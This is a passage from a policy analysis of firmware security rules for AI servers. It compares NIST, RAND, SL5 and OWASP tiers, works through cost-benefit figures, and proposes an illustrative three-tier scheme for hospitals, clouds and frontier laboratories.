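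Only 11% of UK businesses assess the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, according to the UK government's *Government response to the call for views on the code of practice* for software vendors. A small customer that does ask its supplier about security will probably receive a general security certificate, which may contain little information about BMCs or GPU firmware, given the gaps that the Foundation for American Innovation found in common standards.

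The evidence may also have to pass through several contracts. A customer of NVIDIA's cloud service, for instance, may depend on an operator it has never dealt with. A regulator could inspect operators directly and publish the results, so that thousands of small customers would not each have to try to check the same few providers.

### A push towards the largest clouds

If a rule makes servers expensive to own but adds little to the price of renting them, some owners will switch to renting. The $3,775 per GPU in the two-server example comes to 43 cents an hour if the GPU runs all year, and $1.72 an hour if it runs only a quarter of the time. Renting is assumed to cost $2 an hour, so costs of this size could easily persuade a hospital to give up its own servers.

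Small clouds would be affected much less. At a fixed cost of $60,000, a cloud with 100 servers would pay $69 more per GPU each year than one with 1,250 servers, which is less than one cent an hour. Even at a fixed cost of $200,000, the difference would be under three cents an hour. Fixed costs alone would therefore probably drive few customers from small clouds to the largest ones. A slow certification process might drive more, because a new cloud could run out of money while it waited for approval. Customers might also assume that a well-known company complies and not bother to check a smaller one.

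The wording of the rule could favour some companies too. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that a standard based on one technical design helps firms whose products already match it. If a rule described attestation in NVIDIA's terms, other chip makers would have to copy NVIDIA's design or persuade regulators to accept their own. Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying what the evidence must show, such as the version and integrity of each piece of firmware, and letting each chip maker choose the method.

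Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, called the concentration of cloud computing "both a market failure and a national security risk" in comments reported by the San Antonio Observer about recent outages. Firmware could add to that risk. A large cloud may run the same version on thousands of servers, so a single flaw or faulty update could affect all of them.

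Moving to a cloud may still make a hospital safer. A large provider can employ firmware specialists and keep spare servers, while the hospital may have left its BMC untouched for years. But the hospital would then share a provider with customers it doesn't know, and SemiAnalysis found serious weaknesses at some GPU clouds. The benefit depends on how well the hospital protected its own server and which provider it chooses.

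Lawmakers can limit the pressure to switch by keeping fixed compliance costs low for owners without outside tenants. A fixed cost of $5,000 would add only about four cents an hour to the cost of each GPU running all year at a two-server site.

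## Setting requirements by how critical a system is

Lawmakers would need a tiered requirement, with stricter firmware measures for more critical systems, to keep costs low for an owner with two servers while demanding much more of a large cloud. A system's criticality is how much harm its owner and others would suffer if someone compromised it. Proposals often use the word without specifying the kind of harm, although the kind of harm affects both who belongs in the top tier and which measures would help.

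### Function, contents and dependence

Some systems are critical because of their function. If a hospital uses an AI model to decide which brain scans a doctor reads first, a wrong or missing answer could delay urgent treatment. The most useful firmware measures for such a system are those that keep it working correctly, such as automatic recovery, careful testing of updates and a spare server.

Other systems are critical because of what they hold. A company that trains the most capable AI models could stop its training cluster for a day without hurting anyone outside the company. But if a thief copied a model's weights, the company could never undo the theft. For these systems, attestation and protection against physical tampering matter more than quick recovery.

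A system can also be critical because many people depend on the same hardware. A GPU cloud might do nothing dangerous itself and own no valuable model, but still serve hundreds of customers on servers whose BMCs share one management network. Its priorities are to isolate those BMCs and rewrite firmware between tenants.

A rule based only on function would put the frontier laboratory in a low tier. One based only on contents could leave out a cloud whose operator doesn't know what its tenants store, and one based only on dependence would leave out the hospital.

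### The US federal impact levels

US federal agencies sort their systems by potential harm. For each system, an agency rates the damage from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads the information), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (nobody can use it). Each rating is low, moderate or high, and takes account of harm to individuals, other organisations and the country. The system's impact level is the highest of the three:

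$$\text{level} = \max(\text{confidentiality}, \text{integrity}, \text{availability})$$

If the hospital's system had moderate ratings for confidentiality and availability but a high rating for integrity, it would be a high-impact system. NIST justifies this rule on the grounds that a compromise of one property usually affects the others. That reasoning applies well to firmware, since an intruder who controls a BMC may be able to read data, alter it and cut the power.

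The drawback is that the final level no longer shows why the system received it. A system rated high only for availability starts with the same controls as one that holds secrets. Agencies can adjust these controls afterwards, but must record a justification for any they remove.

The table shows where NIST's 2020 baselines place the controls most relevant to firmware.

| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
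|---|---|---|---|
| Fix known flaws (SI-2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deal with components that no longer have support (SA-22) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check software, firmware and information for unauthorised changes (SI-7) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check signatures before installing chosen software or firmware (SI-7(15)) | No | No | Yes |
| Resist and detect tampering (SR-9) | No | No | Yes |
| Set deadlines for fixing flaws (SI-2(3)) | No | No | No |
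| Verify the boot process (SI-7(9)) | No | No | No |
| Protect boot firmware (SI-7(10)) | No | No | No |

None of the three baselines includes either of the two controls that specifically cover boot firmware. An agency could therefore meet the high baseline without them, although it might do some of the same work under SI-7, the general integrity control. The Foundation for American Innovation's proposed overlay for AI training clusters would start from the high baseline, so it would have to add both controls.

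The omission is partly deliberate. NIST's baselines don't assume that an organisation faces insiders or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay hidden for a long time). NIST expects organisations that do face them to need extra controls. US national security systems follow a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253. It calls for boot integrity checks on every component that supports such checks, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

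Existing US practice therefore offers little support for making boot-firmware controls a universal minimum. Supporters could fairly reply that NIST's baselines date from 2020, before CISA confirmed attacks on AMI's BMC firmware, and that many new servers already have secure boot. NIST also acknowledges that its baselines assume an organisation has the staff and resources to carry them out, which a small business may not.

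NIST's newer work on AI mostly starts from the moderate level. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline for an overlay on predictive AI. It assumed that every system covered was moderate-impact and asked readers whether this was right. One of the outline's two example systems predicts when equipment will fail, and the other screens job applicants. A mistake by the first system could have much worse consequences if the equipment is in a power station rather than a warehouse. The outline's unfinished list of controls includes SI-7 but neither boot control. Guo and colleagues also built their May 2026 overlay for high-performance computing on the moderate baseline.

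### RAND's levels, based on the attacker

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks security by the attacker a system should withstand. Its researchers identified 38 ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In outline, the five security levels (SLs) aim to stop:

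- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations
- SL5: those organisations' highest-priority operations

Specifying the attacker makes it easier to choose firmware measures. Closing a BMC's internet port helps against hackers scanning for easy targets, but not against an employee who can reach the server and install a memory interposer costing less than $1,000. An operator that wants protection from insiders therefore needs physical safeguards as well as attestation.

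The approach is harder to turn into law, because an operator can usually estimate the harm from an attack better than it can predict who will attack. The levels could also lead to expensive demands on small organisations. Cybercrime groups attack hospitals, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* points out that SL2 does not protect against such groups. A hospital that followed the scale literally would need SL3 for its single GPU server. RAND designed the levels to protect valuable model weights, which the hospital may not have.

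### What the SL5 draft demands of AI chips

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, published the first draft of a standard for the highest level in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of public research. The standard is mainly intended for laboratories close to automating AI research. Contributors include security chiefs from AI laboratories and heads of security companies that could gain business from such a standard.

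The draft is an overlay on NIST's controls. Its strictest hardware rules apply inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks for the systems that have direct access to the most sensitive models. Each AI chip there must:

- verify its own start-up and accept only firmware signed by its maker, even if an intruder controls the server
- prove its identity and firmware version to a remote checker, and authenticate other chips before exchanging data with them
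- block the server's access to sensitive parts of its memory
- run only signed code, including the small programs that make up an AI job
- encrypt data sent to other chips
- have protection against physical tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data

The list includes both boot-firmware controls missing from the federal baselines. Thiergart and colleagues consider firmware protection essential because the firmware implements the chip's other defences. An intruder who changed the firmware could switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

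Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor. TEE.fail, the interposer attack on GPU attestation, exploited a similar dependence by forging the processor's report. Chip makers also don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

Another gap is that checking each program's signature wouldn't stop "composition attacks", in which an intruder combines permitted operations to do something forbidden. For example, one signed program might copy data between memory areas and another might send an area's contents to the server. Each is harmless in normal use, but together they could leak a model.

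Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The GPU's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, a laboratory could merge many small operations into larger programs and test those for leaks. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would make the laboratory's software harder to write.

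Chip makers have to design most of these features before they manufacture a chip, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to request them years earlier. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time. A law that required all of these features immediately would probably leave laboratories with no commercial chip they could use.

The draft also includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, in case the other defences fail. With a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model out over the network would take about 116 days. The limit helps against theft even if an intruder has altered the firmware, but it doesn't prevent sabotage.

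Even supporters of SL5 don't propose implementing it everywhere now. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. Nevo, who led the RAND report, similarly recommends developing the tools first, and leaves open whether the government should later require them, pay for them or rely on voluntary adoption.

### OWASP's three levels

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, sorts the 191 requirements in its AI Security Verification Standard into three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, such as those that serve customers or process personal data, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most of them. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, valuable targets and regulated industries.

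The standard has a chapter on infrastructure and appears to include hardware checks on AI accelerators, but it is mainly about AI applications. Its levels depend on both what a system does and what data it holds, with no separate category for hardware that many customers share. The levels can also overlap, so a law would need clearer tests for choosing between them. For example, a hospital's program for sorting scans is an internal tool, processes personal data and is used in a regulated industry, so the hospital could justify choosing any of the three levels.

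### An illustrative scheme with three tiers

The scheme below is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It takes a common minimum from the federal baselines, adds checks for shared servers, and reserves the most demanding measures for systems that a state's best hackers might target. A system enters a higher tier if it meets any one of that tier's conditions.

| Tier | Which systems | Firmware measures | Evidence |
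|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Every AI server | Firmware that its maker still supports, signed updates, management ports closed to outsiders | Short declaration, with occasional network scans |
| Middle | Servers rented to outside tenants; systems whose failure could directly injure people or stop an essential service; large stores of sensitive data | The floor, plus an inventory of firmware versions, and attestation when hardware arrives and between tenants | Records that an auditor can sample |
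| Top | Systems with direct access to the weights of the most capable models, or whose compromise could cause harm on a national scale | The middle tier, plus continuous attestation, independent firmware review and tamper protection | Outside inspection |

#### The floor

An owner with one server should be able to afford the minimum requirements. A regulator could find open management ports without site visits by scanning the internet, as runZero did. All three federal baselines already require dealing with unsupported components.

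Signature checks appear only in the high baseline, but makers of current AI servers generally build them in, so most owners would just have to leave them on. If a server no longer receives firmware updates, such as one with HPE's iLO 4, its owner could isolate it for a limited period while planning a replacement.

#### The middle tier

An inventory lets an operator find affected servers quickly when a manufacturer announces a flaw. Attestation on arrival can reveal firmware that someone altered during delivery or under a previous owner. Repeating attestation between tenants catches changes the last customer made, provided the operator also rewrites any firmware that attestation doesn't cover.

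Some of the necessary tools already exist. NVIDIA's *Platform and Hardware Requirements* says that before a server in a confidential-computing cluster starts a customer's containers, it checks that its GPU firmware, secure boot and memory encryption, among other things, are in the expected state. NVIDIA also says that a GPU in confidential mode must go through a reset that clears it before starting a new secure session.

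These steps apply to the GPU and the main server. A middle-tier rule would also have to name the BMC and network cards, because a GPU reset doesn't rewrite their firmware.

#### The top tier

Continuous attestation would follow MITRE's draft framework, which repeats some checks every minute, but would have to take a new measurement of the GPU's firmware each time. Independent review could use the Open Compute Project's programme, in which outside companies examine a maker's firmware. The rule could not require tamper protection until suitable chips are available. Until then, it could require guarded rooms, tamper-evident seals and two people present for any work on a server.

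Thiergart and colleagues would also have laboratories test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to see whether the chips reject unsigned firmware and keep the server out of protected memory. This is a good way to find a design fault that every chip shares, but it is much less likely to find a few altered chips. If an attacker had tampered with 10 GPUs in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

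### Five organisations under the scheme

| Organisation | Harm if its function fails | Value of what it holds | Others on the same hardware | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up renting GPUs | Depends on its product | Its own model and users' data | The provider's other tenants | Middle, mostly through its provider |
| Hospital with one GPU server | Limited if doctors check every scan | Scans in progress | None | Floor |
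| University cluster | Delayed research | Mostly open research data | Its own researchers | Floor, with a middle-tier section for sensitive work |
| Cloud with 10,000 GPUs | Depends on its tenants | Tenants' models and data | Hundreds of customers | Middle |
| Frontier laboratory | Limited if training stops briefly | Very valuable model weights | Its own staff, and other tenants if it rents | Top for systems with direct access to weights |

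The start-up would need a provider that met the middle tier, and would inherit most of the controls from the provider. If it chose its own GPU driver, it would still have to install a current one, because the driver includes the GSP firmware. If the start-up later sold a medical product, it could stay with the same provider but would need its own plan for a server failure.

The hospital's server only has to meet the minimum requirements because doctors check the model's results, the server deletes scans after processing them, and nobody outside the hospital uses it. If it stored every patient's records, it would have to meet stricter requirements. Meeting them would be fairly inexpensive because the seller could run the attestation when it delivered the server, and without tenants there would be no later handovers to check.

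Most university researchers submit jobs without administrator rights on a whole server, so they have less opportunity to alter firmware than a cloud's bare-metal tenants. A university could therefore apply only the minimum requirements to most of its cluster. It could keep patient data or a company's confidential work in a separate middle-tier section, but that section would need its own management network to prevent an intruder from reaching its BMCs through those in the rest of the cluster.

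The middle tier would be practical for the cloud only with automation. If each of its 1,250 servers changed tenants every 30 days, the cloud would handle about 15,200 changes a year, or 42 a day. With eight GPUs per server, it would need about 122,000 GPU checks a year. If one check in 10,000 failed for a harmless reason, staff would have about 12 false alarms a year to investigate.

Checking every GPU once a minute would produce far more:

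$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}440 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 1{,}440 \text{ false alarms a day}$$

This is a strong reason to keep continuous attestation out of the middle tier until makers can show that harmless failures are much rarer.

The frontier laboratory would not have to apply the top-tier requirements to every GPU it owns. In the SL5 draft, experiments designed by AI models run outside the Weight Enclaves, on machines without direct access to the weights. A laboratory that organised its work this way could use middle-tier servers for much of its research. If it rented its training cluster, the cloud company would have to carry out the top-tier measures that depend on physical access.

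### How much risk a measure has to remove

The choice of tier should depend on how much harm a measure prevents for its cost. Under the earlier inequality, a firmware programme is worth its cost to society if it reduces the yearly probability of a damaging attack by more than

$$\Delta p = \frac{\text{yearly cost}}{\text{total loss from an attack}}$$

Here the total loss includes harm to other people. The table uses yearly costs from the earlier cost model. Both the costs and the losses are invented.

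| Programme | Yearly cost | Loss from one attack | Necessary cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, full programme | $60,400 | $2 million | 3.02 percentage points |
| Two servers, basic settings and a yearly check | $5,400 | $2 million | 0.27 percentage points |
| Cloud with 1,250 servers | $310,000 | $1 billion | 0.031 percentage points |

To be worthwhile, the full programme has to lower the yearly probability of such an attack by three percentage points at the small organisation, almost 100 times the reduction needed at the cloud. If the small organisation's probability were only 2% to begin with, even perfect protection couldn't lower it enough. The basic programme could still be worthwhile, because it would need to remove only about a seventh of that 2%.

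The result for the cloud can tolerate a large error in either estimate. If its programme cost ten times as much, or an attack caused only $100 million of harm, the necessary cut would still be about 0.3 percentage points. If both were true, it would be 3.1 points, which would put the cloud in the same position as the small organisation.

The calculation is less helpful for the frontier laboratory. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, mostly for things other than firmware. Suppose a facility cost $20 billion over ten years, or $2 billion a year. To justify that cost, it would need to cut the yearly probability of a $100 billion loss by two percentage points, or of a $1 trillion loss by 0.2 points. Nobody can estimate the harm from a stolen frontier model precisely enough to choose between these figures, so the requirements for the top tier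 have to depend largely on a political judgement about national security.

### Gaming the thresholds

Companies will try to stay below any threshold that costs them money. If the middle tier started at 1,000 GPUs, a company with 1,200 could divide them between two subsidiaries. The rule could prevent this by counting together all servers that share a management network or update system, whichever subsidiary owns them. A company could still avoid the threshold by separating these systems, but that would also stop an intruder from reaching all 1,200 GPUs at once, which is part of the protection the rule was meant to provide.

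Regulators should also prefer conditions they can check over estimates of harm. An auditor can find out from contracts whether a company rents servers to outsiders, but would find it much harder to verify the company's claim that an attack would cost less than $10 million.

The value of a model is also harder to check. The SL5 draft lets each organisation decide which of its models need the highest protection. That is reasonable for a voluntary standard, but under a law, it would give laboratories a reason to understate their models' capabilities. A regulator would need its own capability tests, or a rough substitute such as the amount of computing used in training.

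### Systems whose use changes

A hospital might buy a server for research and two years later use it to sort emergency scans. The scheme could require owners to review a system's tier whenever its use changes, and at least once a year. Owners can update settings and inventories within weeks, but adding a missing root of trust usually means buying new hardware. Owners whose systems might move to a higher tier would therefore be wise to buy servers with a root of trust from the start, even if the minimum requirements don't include one.

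Cloud tenants change too often for this kind of review. It would be simpler to classify each server by the most demanding use its operator allows. To keep some servers out of the top tier, a cloud operator would have to ban top-tier work on them in its contracts and enforce the ban.

A laboratory may also discover only after training that a model is more capable than expected. Nevo suggests building small, highly secure facilities that could run such a model in an emergency. Moving the model there would protect it from later theft, but would not help if an intruder had already copied it during training.

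### Misjudged criticality

An operator may honestly misjudge how critical its system is. The GPU cloud had a server hosting a company that sold public access to AI models, so people it might never have heard of depended on it. Laboratories can also settle for less protection than outsiders think necessary. Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning, in version 2.0 of its safety framework, only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

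A mistake about the size of the loss can reverse the decision. If an attack on the two-server organisation would cost $20 million instead of $2 million, the full programme would need to cut the yearly probability of an attack by only 0.3 percentage points to justify its cost. Regulators should be able to move a system to a higher level after an incident or a customer complaint. Owners should be able to appeal, because regulators make mistakes too, and placing a system too high wastes money that could have paid for better passwords or backups.

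A universal requirement would avoid these errors because nobody would have to judge how critical each system is, but no single level of protection suits both the university's open research and the cloud's tenants. The tiered scheme's minimum requirements at least limit the damage when an operator ends up in too low a tier.

### Low-tier work on shared hardware

Tiers should apply to the hardware rather than to customers' work. If they applied to the work, a cloud could give its cheapest server only basic protection. An attacker who wants to reach a bank's model may start by renting that server, and the bank itself might rent it the following month. Under a hardware rule, a server would take the highest tier of any work the operator permits on it, much as a federal system takes its highest impact rating. Other servers on the same management network would take that tier too.

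Customers with unimportant work would then pay for protection they don't need themselves. The extra cost would be small for the middle tier. At $31 per GPU a year, the cloud with 1,250 servers would have to charge about a third of a cent more per GPU per hour.

The top tier would add much more. A cloud provider that rented some of its servers to a frontier laboratory would have good reason to give those servers their own building, management network and update system, to avoid upgrading its other servers. It would also have to reflash and attest the firmware of any server it moved between the two groups.
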